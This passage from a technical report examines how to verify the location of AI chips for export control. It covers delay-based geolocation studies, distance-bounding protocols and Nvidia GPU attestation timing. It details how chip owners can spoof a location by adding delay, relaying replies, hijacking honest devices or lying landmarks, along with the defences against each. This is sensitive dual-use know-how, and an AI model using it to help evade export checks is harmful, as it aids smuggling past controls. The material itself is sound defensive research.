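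They then compared the area that CBG++ produced with the advertised country. The claim was credible for 989 servers (44%), because the area lay entirely inside that country or other evidence placed the server there. It was false for 638 (28%), of which 401 were not even on the advertised continent. The remaining 642 (28%) were uncertain, after lists of known data centres and records of which servers shared a network had resolved another 353 uncertain cases. For example, one predicted area covered parts of both Chile and Argentina but contained data centres only in Chile.

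False claims were most common for countries where it is hard to rent a server. The ten countries with the most advertised servers accounted for 84% of the credible claims and only 11% of the false ones. Many of the servers were really in places where hosting is cheap and reliable, such as the Czech Republic, Germany and the Netherlands.

The study is encouraging for export control because a verifier could often reject a claimed country without knowing the true one. An area covering Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany is too large to identify the host country, but it rules out North Korea. However, the circles were calibrated, so a finding of "false" is strong statistical evidence, not physical proof. Sheng and colleagues point out that the method gives no guarantee about a dishonest machine's location. The subtraction is a particular weakness, because extra delay on the return trip to Frankfurt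 would make the researchers subtract too much and draw the circles too small. A landmark that times a chip's signed reply directly needs to subtract only processing time.

### What added delay can move

A chip's owner can delay the reply to each landmark by a different amount. Added delay can only enlarge a distance bound, which is a circle around the landmark that must contain the chip. But if the verifier treats the centre of the area where the circles overlap as the chip's position, the owner can shift that centre by enlarging some circles more than others.

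Suppose the owner in the three-landmark example wants the chip to appear 300 km farther east. The circles around A and C would have to grow, and the circle around B would have to shrink. The owner delays the replies to A and C by 5 ms, which increases their calibrated radii from 550 to 800 km, but cannot speed up the reply to B. The estimated position moves about 130 km, mostly eastwards, and is still about 200 km from the false location. The overlap grows from 14,000 to about 190,000 km², which might alert the verifier. If the radii are calculated at fibre speed instead, those around A and C grow from 1,100 to 1,600 km, and the chip is still inside all three circles.

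Calibrated circles keep part of this protection, since a circle that already contained the chip will still contain it after delay is added. Rings don't keep it, because extra delay moves a ring's inner edge outwards along with its outer edge, so the ring can exclude the chip's true location.

In 2010, Gill and colleagues measured how well this kind of cheating works against CBG. They used delays among 50 machines in North America belonging to PlanetLab, a network of research servers. Each machine took a turn as the target while the other 49 acted as landmarks, and the researchers tried to make it appear at 50 false locations, 40 of them in the United States. One simulated attacker worked out how much delay to add from the speed of light in fibre. Another knew every landmark's best line. For moves within North America, the results were:

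| Result | Attacker using fibre speed | Attacker who knows the best lines |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance from the false location | 1,143 km | 671 km |
| Median miss for each km of attempted move | 0.7 km | 0.4 km |
| Moves within 45 degrees of the intended direction | 74% | 91% |
| Canadian machines that appeared to be in the United States | 65% | 89% |

Both attackers could often make a machine appear to be in a country of their choice, though not in a specific city. Their success with countries is the more worrying result for export control, but only three of the machines were in Canada.

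The obvious defence is to reject an estimate when the overlap is suspiciously large. Gill and colleagues tried a limit of 1 million km², the area of a circle with a radius of about 560 km. Only 36% of attempts by the attacker using fibre speed passed this check. The attacker who knew the best lines added more delay, which made the false positions more accurate but the overlaps larger, and only 17% of those attempts passed. Small shifts were harder to catch, with 74% of attempts escaping detection when the attacker using fibre speed tried to shift a machine's estimated position by less than 1,000 km.

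The 74% is the share of attempts that passed the size check, regardless of where the estimate ended up, so it is not the chance of moving a machine 1,000 km undetected. At the median rate of 0.7 km per kilometre, an attempt to move a machine 1,000 km would put the estimate about 700 km from the false location. A verifier could also set a stricter limit than 1 million km², but this would reject more honest machines on congested networks.

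Landmark placement provides another defence. Gill and colleagues advise putting landmarks in the region that needs protection, because a machine outside that region would have to shorten its delays to all of them to appear inside it. For AI chips, that region is the permitted countries. A chip in Shanghai can make itself look farther from landmarks in Japan, but not closer.

Information about routers can help the verifier, but an owner may be able to fake it. If all traffic enters the owner's network through a single router, the delay on the last stretch should be the same for every landmark. The verifier can therefore detect delays added only for some landmarks, and can cancel most of their effect by using the smallest value. But a cloud company with its own wide network could report routers that don't exist and invent the delays between them. Gill and colleagues argue that an owner with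 three or more widely separated entry points could in theory appear to be anywhere. They conclude that methods using routes are less secure against such an opponent than methods using delay alone, although invented routes tend to contain odd detours that a verifier might notice. Invented routers don't affect a distance bound, because it doesn't depend on routers.

### Checks that make delay count against the cheater

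A verifier can also use a test that extra delay makes harder to pass. Abdou and colleagues designed Client Presence Verification (CPV), in which three landmarks check whether a device is inside the triangle they form. The landmarks measure the delays between themselves and to the device, and treat each delay as a length. The device forms a smaller triangle with each pair of landmarks. The areas of these three triangles add up to the area of the large one if the device is inside it, and to more if the device is outside. The absolute speed of the network doesn't matter, because the method only compares lengths with one another.

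The researchers prove that on a flat surface, increasing a point's distances from the corners of the triangle can't make it appear to be inside if it is outside. Very uneven delays can produce impossible triangles, in which one side is longer than the other two combined, and the method counts them against the device. The proof assumes delays are proportional to distances, but on the real internet, a device with faster connections to the landmarks than they have with one another would look closer than it is.

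Abdou and colleagues tested CPV in 2013 with 80 PlanetLab machines in the United States and Canada. They formed 34 triangles, the smallest about the size of Maryland and the largest about the size of Spain. For each triangle, every other machine claimed to be at the centre, which produced 146 claims from machines inside and 2,301 from machines outside. CPV wrongly rejected 13% of the machines inside and accepted 7% of those outside. Honest machines close to an edge caused much of the error, because settings lenient enough to accept them also accepted more machines from outside. When the researchers excluded honest machines whose distance from the nearest edge was less than a tenth of that edge's length, wrong rejections fell to 2% and wrong acceptances to 1%.

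Those rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the best settings for each triangle using the same measurements they used to score it. The outside machines also added no delay, so the experiment didn't test that attack, and only the geometrical argument supports the claim of resistance to it.

VerLoc, developed by Kohls and Diaz, checks for inconsistencies instead. It has no trusted landmarks. The servers in a network measure the delays between them and publish the results, which anyone can use to estimate each server's position. The calculation begins with a guessed position and adjusts it until the distances on the map fit the measured delays as closely as possible. VerLoc then gives each server a confidence score, which is the share of its measurements that imply a plausible signal speed.

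A server that gives a false location usually claims to be nearer to some honest servers than it is. It can't shorten its delays to those servers, so its replies look far too slow for the claimed distance, and its score drops. The test has to be lenient because more than half of an honest server's measurements can fall outside the plausible range even when nobody is cheating. Kohls and Diaz accept any score of at least 0.2.

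Kohls and Diaz simulated 1,000 servers in Europe, 50 of which claimed to be in the wrong country. Between a third and a half of the false claims succeeded without the score, and none succeeded with it. The simulated cheaters knew how the system worked and matched their delays to their false locations, but those locations were random. They note that a cheater just across a border from the claimed country would be more likely to succeed, because an error of less than 100 km could be enough.

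### When landmarks lie

A dishonest landmark can make a distance bound wrong, which added delay can't do. The verifier relies on the landmark's clock and stated position, so if the landmark reports a shorter time than it measured, or misstates where it is, the resulting circle can exclude the chip. The servers in VerLoc serve as one another's landmarks, so two cheaters can report any delay they like between them. To limit this, the system assigns measurements using an unpredictable random number, so that a cheater can't choose accomplices as its landmarks.

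In the simulation, VerLoc accepted no false claims when up to 25% of the servers were cheating, and three when 30% were. But it wrongly rejected 23 honest servers when only 20% were cheating, and 105 when 30% were.

Sheng and colleagues, at the company Witness Chain, designed BFT-PoLoc to tolerate dishonest landmarks. (BFT usually stands for Byzantine fault tolerance, the ability of a system to work when some of its members behave arbitrarily.) If ten landmarks time a chip and at most three of them are lying, the chip must be inside at least seven of the circles. BFT-PoLoc calculates how far the chip could be from the claimed location in every compass direction, according to each landmark. In each direction, it discards as many of the shortest distances as there could be lying landmarks, then takes the shortest distance left. The largest result across all directions is the claim's uncertainty,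 the farthest the chip could be from the claimed location.

Ignoring landmarks makes the estimate much less precise when there are few of them. In the three-landmark example, allowing for one landmark giving false data means accepting any place inside at least two of the three calibrated circles. The possible area grows from 14,000 to about 440,000 km².

Dishonest landmarks can also corrupt the calibration. If they exaggerate their distance from the others, signals seem to travel faster than they do, and all the circles become too large. BFT-PoLoc therefore discards the measurements with the highest ratios of distance to delay. But some of those may be honest readings from fast connections, and without them the circles could be too small. To compensate, BFT-PoLoc suggests multiplying all distances by a correction factor, such as 1.2.

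The chip provably can't be farther from its claimed location than the calculated uncertainty, provided that no more landmarks are dishonest than the system allows for and that honest landmarks never underestimate a distance. Calibration can't guarantee the second condition, because a chip may have a faster connection than any in the calibration data. In practice, the system also tolerated few dishonest landmarks. With 450 landmarks in and around the United States, it could handle 2% being dishonest while misclassifying 12% of machines that reported a false location. To tolerate up to 10%, it had to ignore a 60-degree range of directions, so the result no longer covered a chip that was actually in one of those directions.

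A verifier of AI chips would probably run its own landmarks, so it would have less reason to distrust them than an open network would. But it would also have fewer landmarks to compare when trying to detect a bad one. If only one landmark is close enough to a chip to confirm that it is in an allowed location, the verifier can't check that result against another landmark's.

### What calibration gains and what it costs

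The table lists the main results when nobody interferes with the delays. All of them date from before 2025 and may not reflect current performance, since cables and routes change. They also measure different things. A position error is the distance between the estimated and true positions, whereas BFT-PoLoc's figure is the largest error its measurements would allow.

| Method | Setting | Result |
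|---|---|---|
| CBG (2004) | United States | Mean error 182 km |
| CBG (2004) | Europe | Mean error 78 km |
| Octant (2007) | Gains level off after 15 landmarks | Median error 35–40 km |
| CBG, retested in 2018 | 190 computers worldwide | True location inside the area for 90% |
| Octant, rebuilt in 2018 | 190 computers worldwide | True location inside the area for about 50% |
| Spotter, rebuilt in 2018 | 190 computers worldwide | More than 10,000 km off for half |
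| CPV (2013 test) | US and Canada, 3 landmarks per triangle | 13% of true claims rejected, 7% of false ones accepted |
| VerLoc (simulation) | Europe, usually at least 80 landmarks | Median error 103 km, country correct for 92% |
| VerLoc (live network) | Europe, 40 or 80 landmarks | Median error 60 km, mean 178 km |
| BFT-PoLoc (2024) | United States, 37 landmarks | Uncertainty below 1,000 km for about 85% |
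| BFT-PoLoc (2024) | United States, 450 landmarks | Uncertainty below 1,000 km for about 95% |

VerLoc's live results come from 943 servers in Nym, a privacy network whose operators report their own locations, so some of the largest errors may be due to false or careless reports. Most reported locations were close to the predicted positions, but a few were very far away, which raised the mean error above the median.

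Apart from the 2018 tests, these results come from Europe and North America, which have many cables and landmarks. Smugglers have allegedly sent chips through Malaysia and Singapore. The RIPE Atlas network had far fewer fixed machines in Asia than in Europe when Weinberg and colleagues used it, so a verifier shouldn't expect a median error of 60 km in Asia without testing.

Sheng and colleagues also measured how much precision a verifier loses by not calibrating. Using 450 landmarks, they calculated the uncertainty for honest machines in the United States in three ways. Their own calibration, which records the longest distance seen at each delay, kept the uncertainty below 1,000 km for about 95% of the machines. CBG's straight line did so for about 85%, and the speed of light in fibre, which requires no calibration, did so for 67%.

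They then tested 206 machines in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba that claimed to be in the United States. With the researchers' calibration, all 206 had an uncertainty above 1,000 km, so a limit at that distance rejected them all, along with 5% of the honest machines. Raising the limit to 1,500 km rejected only 2% of the honest machines but accepted 10% of the false claims. None of the 206 had a private link faster than the connections in the calibration data. A smuggler with such a link could defeat the calibrated limit. A verifier that used fibre speed instead of the calibration would be safe against any link made of ordinary fibre, but with a 1,000 km limit it would reject a third of the honest machines.

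## Distance-bounding protocols and the frauds they were designed to stop

A round-trip time puts an upper limit on a chip's distance only if the chip could not have answered early and no nearer machine answered for it. A distance-bounding protocol is a timed exchange designed so that both kinds of cheating almost always fail. Cryptographers developed these protocols mainly for bank cards, door passes and other devices meant to work over short distances. Much of their work also applies to AI chips, although the distances are far longer.

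### Why a valid reply does not show that a device is near

Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can play two grandmasters by post, passing each one's moves to the other, and will either beat one of them or draw with both. Drimer and Murdoch (2007), in *Keep your enemies close*, trace this example to Conway in 1976 and show that the same trick works on British payment cards. In their scenario, a customer pays for lunch at a restaurant with a fake card terminal. The terminal passes messages between her card and an accomplice's counterfeit card in a jeweller's shop, so she unknowingly pays for a diamond ring. The bank receives a genuine reply from her card. Drimer and Murdoch tested this on a live shop terminal, with the consent of the merchant and the cardholder, and the payment went through.

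Detecting a relay by timing would have required much stricter time limits than the equipment of the day imposed. One card reader, made for online banking, completed transactions even when the researchers added three seconds of delay. That is enough time for light to make a round trip to a card 450,000 km away, which is farther than the Moon. Thieves also use relays on cars, forwarding the signal from a key that is still in the owner's house.

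For AI chips, the equivalent is a machine in Osaka that passes a landmark's challenges to a chip in Shanghai and returns the chip's signatures. The signatures are valid, so only the round-trip time can reveal the extra distance.

### Four ways to cheat

Researchers distinguish four frauds by who takes part in them. *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols* (Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2012) added the fourth, distance hijacking. The examples below assume a landmark in Osaka and a chip in Shanghai that is supposed to be in Osaka.

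| Fraud | Who cheats | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distance fraud | The prover, alone | The chip sends its reply before the challenge reaches it. |
| Mafia fraud | An outsider, while the prover follows the rules | A machine in Osaka questions the unmodified chip in advance and uses its answers. |
| Terrorist fraud | The prover and an accomplice near the verifier | A modified chip gives a machine in Osaka the temporary secrets it needs to answer quickly. |
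| Distance hijacking | The prover, exploiting an honest device | An honest chip in Osaka answers the timed challenges, and the chip in Shanghai claims the answers as its own. |

In terrorist fraud, the prover helps its accomplice but by definition doesn't hand over its long-term secret key, because the verifier could not tell the two apart if both had it. Cremers and colleagues argue that, with slightly broader definitions, the four frauds cover every case in which a verifier calculates too short a distance.

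When distance bounding is applied to AI chips, the prover is the chip, not its owner. An unmodified chip follows the protocol even if it has been smuggled. An owner who can only redirect the chip's traffic is therefore an outsider to the protocol and can attempt only mafia fraud. The other three frauds require a chip that breaks the protocol or a machine with a copy of the chip's key.

### Brands and Chaum's protocol

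Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, designed the first complete protocol, which they presented in 1993. They wanted a bank card to be able to check that it was close to a real cash machine, so the card was the verifier and the cash machine the prover. In the version with signatures, the exchange has three stages:

1. **Commitment.** The prover picks a random string of bits and sends the verifier a commitment to it. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the verifier can't read the bits yet, and the prover can't change them later.
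2. **Rapid bit exchange.** The verifier sends one random bit and starts its clock. The prover compares this bit with the next bit of its secret string and immediately returns 0 if they match or 1 if they differ (an operation called XOR). The verifier stops its clock, and the two repeat this for every bit in the string.
3. **Final signature.** The prover opens the commitment and signs a record of all the challenge and reply bits.

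If the secret string is 0110 and the challenges are 1100, the replies are 1010. The verifier accepts the result if the replies fit the opened commitment, the signature matches the verifier's own record, and every reply arrived in time.

A distant prover that wants to seem closer has to reply before the challenge bit arrives. The right reply depends on that bit, so the prover has to guess and is right half the time. Without the commitment, the prover could send any bit early and later claim a secret string that matched its reply.

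An outsider near the verifier, unlike the prover, doesn't know the secret bits. It can send the real prover a guessed challenge in advance and work out the secret bit from the answer. But the prover will then sign a record containing the guessed challenge, which matches the verifier's record only if the guess was right. The outsider's chance of success is again one half per round.

After *n* rounds, either cheater has a (1/2)^*n* chance of succeeding. Keeping that chance below one in 100 million takes at least 27 rounds, which reduce it to about one in 134 million.

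### Hancke and Kuhn's two registers

*An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (Hancke and Kuhn, 2005) describes a protocol for contactless cards, which have very little computing power. Such a card might take several milliseconds to do a cryptographic calculation, but the distance measurement can tolerate a variation of only tens of nanoseconds in the card's response time. The protocol therefore does all the cryptography before the timed exchange.

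The card and the verifier share a secret key. The verifier begins by sending a nonce, a number it uses only once. Before any timing starts, both sides put the key and the nonce through a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key, and they divide the output into two rows of bits, called registers.

In the timed stage, the verifier sends one random bit per round. If the bit is 0, the card returns the next bit of the first register, and if it is 1, the next bit of the second. The card discards the bit it didn't send. In Hancke and Kuhn's example, the registers are 10011011 and 01110110, and the challenges 01001100 produce the replies 11010111. The verifier has calculated the same registers, so it can check the replies without a final signature.

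This simpler exchange gives a cheater better odds. An outsider can again question the card in advance with a guessed bit:

- If the guess is right, which happens half the time, the outsider has the correct reply.
- If the guess is wrong, the card has discarded the bit the verifier will ask for. The outsider has to guess the reply and is right half the time.

The total chance per round is 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4. A dishonest card acting alone has the same chance, but for a different reason. It has both registers, which on average contain the same bit in half of the positions. In those positions it can reply early without risk, and in the others it has to guess.

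After 27 rounds, a cheater would succeed about once in 2,400 attempts. Getting below one in 100 million takes 65 rounds, since 64 rounds give a chance of 1.01 in 100 million. These figures assume that the outsider can question the card only once per nonce. An outsider who could question it twice with the same nonce, using opposite challenges, would learn the contents of both registers. Hancke and Kuhn suggest that the card can prevent this by contributing a fresh nonce of its own.

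Radio links sometimes garble bits, so a verifier may have to accept a few wrong replies, which also helps cheaters. If it accepts up to three errors in 65 rounds, a cheater's chance of passing rises from less than one in 100 million to about one in 70,000. Running more rounds can bring that chance back down.

Because the verifier also holds the shared key, it could have produced all the replies itself, so a successful run proves nothing to anyone who doesn't trust the verifier. Brands and Chaum's signature proves to others that the prover took part, but not how quickly it answered, because only the verifier's clock recorded that. An export-control agency would face the same limitation if it wanted to convince a court of an AI chip's location.

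### How published protocols failed

Distance hijacking defeats the signature version of Brands and Chaum's protocol. The dishonest prover lets an honest device near the verifier complete the commitment and the rapid bit exchange. The prover then blocks that device's signature and sends its own on the same record. The verifier accepts because nothing before the signature identifies the device that answered.

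Cremers and colleagues examined 19 protocols and found that 10 were vulnerable, including all three versions of Brands and Chaum's protocol that they checked. Hancke and Kuhn's protocol was not vulnerable, because its timed replies come from a key that the verifier shares with one particular card. That protection can still fail if nearby honest devices run a different protocol whose timed replies a cheater can exploit.

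Cremers and colleagues show that sending the commitment and the signature over an encrypted connection, on which both sides have proved their identities, doesn't repair the protocol. The dishonest prover can open one connection to the honest device, posing as a verifier, and another to the real verifier. It copies the commitment from the first connection to the second, while the honest device answers the timed challenges, which travel outside both connections. Including the prover's identity in the commitment does repair the protocol, because nobody else can then claim the secret bits, and it requires no extra messages.

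The researchers used a computer-checked model to prove that their repairs stop the attacks they had found. Earlier models did not guarantee that a protocol was safe from hijacking. A proof of security covers only the kinds of cheating that its model can represent, and some of these models left out a cheater's ability to drown out part of a radio message with a stronger signal. Other protocols have failed against frauds that researchers had known about for years. *Mafia fraud attack against the RČ Distance-Bounding Protocol* (2012) describes such a failure in a protocol that Rasmussen and Čapkun had introduced four years earlier.

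Terrorist fraud is harder to rule out because the prover willingly helps an accomplice. Bussard and Bagga, in *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge to Avoid Real-Time Attacks*, link the prover's private key to the bits it uses in the timed exchange, aiming to ensure that a prover who gives an accomplice everything it needs to answer also gives away the key. This deters people who value their keys, such as cardholders who don't want an accomplice to impersonate them later. Cremers and colleagues point out that it wouldn't deter someone using a stolen card. A smuggler may not care much about keeping one chip's key secret either. If the owner can copy the key out of the chip, no distance-bounding protocol helps verify the chip's location.

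### Counting nanoseconds

Radio systems that measure distances of a few metres have to time signals to within nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, so an error of one nanosecond in the round-trip time changes the distance bound by 15 cm. Processing delay is a serious problem at this scale. If the verifier subtracts 100 nanoseconds for processing and a cheater's hardware takes almost no time, the cheater can seem 15 metres closer than it is.

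Rasmussen and Čapkun (2010), in *Realization of RF Distance Bounding*, found that XOR and register lookups were too slow for this purpose. The operations themselves are quick, but the prover must first convert the radio signal into a 0 or a 1, which typically takes at least 50 nanoseconds. The other conversions needed to receive a bit and send one back bring the delay to about 170 nanoseconds, which corresponds to about 25 metres of distance.

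They designed a prover that returns the challenge signal without decoding it. The prover shifts the signal to one of two other frequencies, and its choice conveys its secret bit. An ordinary radio in the same device decodes the challenge separately, and the prover signs both sides' bits afterwards. In ten measurements, the prototype circuit had an average delay of 0.913 nanoseconds, so even a cheater with instantaneous hardware could appear only about 14 cm closer than it is. The prototype had a fixed output frequency because they didn't build the switch between the two, which they expected to add very little delay. Their design doesn't address terrorist fraud.

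Sound travels about a million times more slowly than light. This might make it easier to time, but it also lets a cheater cut nearly all the travel time by relaying the signal by radio. In *So Near and Yet So Far*, Clulow, Hancke and colleagues (2006) therefore advise designers to use a medium in which signals travel as close as possible to the speed of light in a vacuum. They note that this also counts against wires and optical fibre. A verifier that assumes signals travel at fibre speed takes the same kind of risk, though a smaller one.

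Their other principles concern the signal. The verifier should send one bit at a time, so that the prover can react at once. Each bit should be as short as possible, and the protocol should tolerate errors, since very short signals are easily lost. Ordinary radios instead spread each bit over a relatively long time to make it easier to receive, which lets a cheater with better equipment recognise the bit before it has finished. The radio in one common sensor of the time took 26 microseconds per bit. Exploiting the length of a single bit could therefore change the measured distance by several kilometres, although the sensor's range was only 300 metres.

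Hancke and Kuhn recommended ultra-wideband radio for this reason. It uses very short pulses spread over a wide range of frequencies. The distance a radio system can resolve is roughly the speed of light divided by its bandwidth, the range of frequencies it uses. A common standard for contactless cards had a bandwidth of about 300 kilohertz, which gives a resolution of about a kilometre, while 500 megahertz would give 60 cm. Short pulses also reduce the time a cheater can gain by recognising a bit early.

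Drimer and Murdoch adapted Hancke and Kuhn's protocol to cards that plug into a terminal, and built it on a reprogrammable chip. They believed it was the first distance-bounding protocol to be fully designed and implemented. Their summary, *Distance bounding against smartcard relay attacks*, reports that the protocol worked reliably against a capable attacker and could detect short added distances. Their example exchange has 32 rounds, which would give a cheater about a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding.

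They had first considered simply requiring cards to answer after a fixed delay, and rejected this as a complete defence. Most of a payment exchange is predictable, so a relay could collect those replies from the card in advance. Only the steps that included a random number from the terminal were useful for timing, and there the card had to do a slow calculation. They estimated that one encryption might take 100 milliseconds. A cheater who ran the card 1% faster would save a millisecond, worth 150 km of distance in a round trip. (Drimer and Murdoch give 300 km, the distance light travels one way in that time.)

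### What carries over to chips on the internet

An internet check measures milliseconds. The table converts several delays into distance at the speed of light in a vacuum.

| Delay | Time | Effect on the distance bound |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen and Čapkun's circuit | 0.913 nanoseconds | 14 cm |
| Receiving and answering one bit with ordinary radio hardware | about 170 nanoseconds | 25 m |
| One bit on the sensor's radio | 26 microseconds | 3.9 km |
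| A signature that takes 5 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds | 750 km |
| Average round trip between Tokyo and Osaka | 9.33 milliseconds | 1,399 km |
| Extra delay the online-banking reader accepted | 3 seconds | 450,000 km |

For a verifier that wants to know whether a chip is in Japan or China, 25 metres makes no difference, so the chip can decode the challenge and doesn't need special analogue circuits. Slow cryptography is still a problem, because a few milliseconds of delay can determine whether the circle around a landmark includes China.

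The verifier doesn't need to send single bits either. One internet packet can carry a random 256-bit challenge, which a cheater has a negligible chance of guessing. The landmark can therefore keep only its fastest valid reply and ignore those delayed by congestion. With single-bit rounds, a cheater would guess the right answer at least half the time and could make those replies look as fast as it liked, so the landmark would have to require every reply to arrive in time. A single delayed packet could then make an honest chip fail.

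Clulow and colleagues criticise radio protocols that time whole packets. If the clock runs from the last bit of the challenge to the first bit of the reply, a cheater can guess the end of the challenge and start replying early. Each correct guess gains the duration of two bits. On the sensor's radio, guessing ten bits would succeed about once in a thousand attempts and take 78 km off the distance. On a network connection that carries 10 billion bits per second, the same guess would take off 30 cm. The landmark can prevent this by timing from the first bit of the challenge to the last bit of the reply, but at that network speed, two full-sized packets of 1,500 bytes would then add about 360 metres to the bound.

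The timed reply must still depend on both the challenge and a secret inside the chip. If it didn't depend on the secret, any machine near the landmark could send it. Hancke and Kuhn point out this flaw in Echo, a protocol in which the prover repeats the verifier's random number. An ordinary ping has the same weakness. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes chips that authenticate themselves and respond to pings, which it defines as empty messages. The description may be simplified, but if a chip proved its identity in one message and answered an empty ping in another, a nearby server could answer the ping for it.

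The simplest way to meet both conditions is for the chip to sign the challenge during the timed exchange. But a slow signature loosens the bound. In the earlier example of a landmark in Tokyo, the chip had about 6.5 milliseconds to spare, and a 5-millisecond signature would use up most of that. The verifier could subtract the 5 milliseconds, but if the owner got the chip to sign in 4, the bound would be 150 km too short. The owner couldn't use a faster computer unless the key had left the chip, but might be able to run the chip itself faster.

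Keeping the signature out of the timed phase avoids this choice. The verifier can arrange this in two ways:

- **Signing first.** The chip proves its identity with a signature and agrees on a temporary secret key with the verifier. It then answers the timed challenge with a short calculation that uses the temporary key. Hancke and Kuhn mention this possibility for devices that can produce signatures. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar order for AI chips, which would open an encrypted connection to a server before answering its challenge.
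- **Signing afterwards.** The chip commits to a random string, combines it with the 256-bit challenge by XOR while the clock runs, and then signs the record. This is Brands and Chaum's protocol with one long message in place of many single bits.

In both cases, the timed calculation should take far less than a millisecond, so the verifier can set the processing delay to zero and lose little precision.

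Splitting the exchange allows hijacking again if nothing ties the timed reply to the chip that signs. This could be a practical problem in export control, since a smuggler may have honest chips in a permitted country as well as smuggled ones elsewhere. If the chip signs first, the timed messages have to use the temporary key, not just be sent alongside the encrypted connection. If it signs afterwards, the commitment has to include the chip's identity. A check without signatures can also need such a link. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes combining a distance bound with a physical fingerprint that identifies a rented chip, and the fingerprint then has to tie the timing to that chip.

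Splitting the exchange also makes terrorist fraud easier. If the chip signs during the timed phase, an accomplice near the landmark can't answer without the long-term key. If the chip signs separately, the accomplice needs only the temporary key or the random string, which a modified chip could send before the timed phase begins. An unmodified chip would keep these secret, so the verifier needs evidence of both the chip's identity and the software it is running.

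## Tying the reply to one particular chip

A location check measures the distance to whatever holds the secret key, so it locates the chip only if the key cannot leave the chip. If an owner copies the key into a cheap computer in Osaka that cannot even run AI models, that computer can give valid replies to every challenge from a nearby landmark while the chip works in Shanghai. O'Gara and colleagues therefore treat a key that the owner cannot read as a requirement for the whole method, and they list how to protect it among their open research questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls protecting the key the main security issue for checks that rely on the chip instead of on inspectors.

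### What a GPU can prove about itself

Most AI chips are graphics processors (GPUs). Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can prove their identity by attestation, a signed statement of which chip is replying and what software it is running. Nvidia built this feature for confidential computing, which lets customers run a model on someone else's machine without the operator seeing their data. The customer checks the machine before sending any secrets. Nvidia describes this check as typically a one-time event at start-up, whereas a location check would have to repeat it for months or years.

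The proof starts with a device key, a private key that Nvidia puts into each GPU during manufacture. A chain of certificates connects that key to Nvidia. Nvidia signs a certificate for one key, the holder of that key signs a certificate for the next, and the last certificate contains the GPU's public key. Anyone who trusts Nvidia's first certificate can follow the chain to confirm that a signature came from a genuine Nvidia chip and identify which one.

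A developer's post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes the rest of the process. The verifier supplies a nonce, so the owner can't reuse an old report. The driver, the program on the host computer that controls the GPU, passes the nonce to a dedicated processor inside the GPU. That processor returns a signed attestation report containing the nonce and a set of measurements. The measurements are short codes calculated from the driver and the firmware that starts the chip, so any change to that software would change them. The verifier checks the certificates, including whether Nvidia has revoked any of them, then checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

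Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results a verifier gets, including whether the nonce matches, which driver and firmware versions the GPU has, and whether the measurements match the approved values. The measurements matter for location because the accomplice frauds described earlier need a modified chip.

Census Labs tested the process on Google's cloud with H100 GPUs and Intel processors, and the core steps worked as expected. A government could run most of the check itself, but it would still depend on Nvidia for data. Even an Intel service that checks GPU reports locally gets its approved values and its information about revoked certificates from Nvidia.

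### The host computer in between

A GPU usually has no internet connection of its own, so the challenge arrives at a network card and passes through the host computer's central processor (CPU) before reaching the GPU. The reply takes the same route back. All this equipment belongs to the owner. In a later document on implementing its proposal, IAPS has the CPU run the verification protocol on the GPU's behalf but allows it only to relay messages that the GPU has signed. The CPU must not be able to copy the GPU's credentials or use them remotely.

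Even if the key never leaves the GPU, the GPU may be far from the machine that answers the timed challenge. If the owner connects a GPU in Shanghai to a host in Osaka and the host answers, the distance bound applies to the host, not the GPU. The IAPS design could have this weakness, depending on how chip makers build it. Each landmark opens an encrypted connection and then times several pings. If the connection ends in the host's CPU, the CPU can answer them.

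A signature from the network card would not solve this. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes attestation for Nvidia's network cards and switches, which is separate from the GPU's. The card's signature would show where the card is, but an owner could unplug the card and leave it behind when moving the GPUs.

Some newer products put the CPU and GPU together, which IAPS considers an advantage because it limits how far apart they can be. In those products, a quick reply from the CPU is also good evidence of where the GPU is, as long as the CPU can prove its identity.

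### How long signing takes

The attestation process is far too slow to time as it stands. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured an average of 1.1611 seconds over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0313 seconds, on a server with an Nvidia H200 GPU and Intel processors. If a verifier timed the process without subtracting this delay, it would add about 174,000 km to the distance bound at the speed of light in a vacuum, more than eight times the greatest distance between two places on Earth.

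The 1.16 seconds covers everything from the request to the verifier's verdict, including reports from both the CPU and the GPU. Signing takes only a small part of that time, and measurements on other hardware give a rough idea of how much. *ExclaveFL* (2024) found that the security processor in an AMD CPU returned a signed report in less than 7 ms, and that a virtual security module took 4 ms to create and sign one. *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (2023) tested the standard that Nvidia's GPUs also use for these exchanges. The requester spent 8 to 9 ms on each of the two kinds of message that ask a device for a signature, mostly verifying the signature. A landmark can verify the signature after it has stopped its clock, so verification doesn't have to loosen the bound.

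Even so, a 7 ms signature would use almost all of the 7.2 ms that the Tokyo landmark can allow for the whole round trip.

Subtracting the average signing time from the round-trip time is unsafe even when nobody cheats. The landmark keeps only the shortest round-trip time, which tends to include an unusually quick signature. IAPS suggests about 20 measurements. If attestation times followed a normal distribution with the spread that *EnclaveX* found, and the network delay stayed constant, the fastest of 20 would typically take about 58 ms less than the average. Subtracting the average would then make the bound about 8,800 km too short.

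A cheating owner might also speed the chip up, and a verifier has no obvious way to establish the shortest possible signing time for hardware in someone else's building. An error of 5 ms in that time corresponds to 750 km at the speed of light in a vacuum, more than half the distance from Osaka to Shanghai.

### A quick reply first, a signature afterwards

The remedy is to keep the signature out of the timed phase, as the distance-bounding protocols do. The GPU answers the timed challenge with a short code computed from a temporary key. After the timed phase, it uses its device key to sign a record of the whole exchange, including the messages that set up the temporary key.

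The SPDM benchmark suggests that such a reply could be quick. Once the two sides had set up a secure session, the requester could fetch a random number from the device in 0.415 ms, compared with 0.063 ms without the protection. This is only a rough guide, because the device was a random number generator, not a GPU, and fetching a number is a different task from answering a challenge.

| Operation | Time | Added to the distance bound at vacuum speed |
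|---|---|---|
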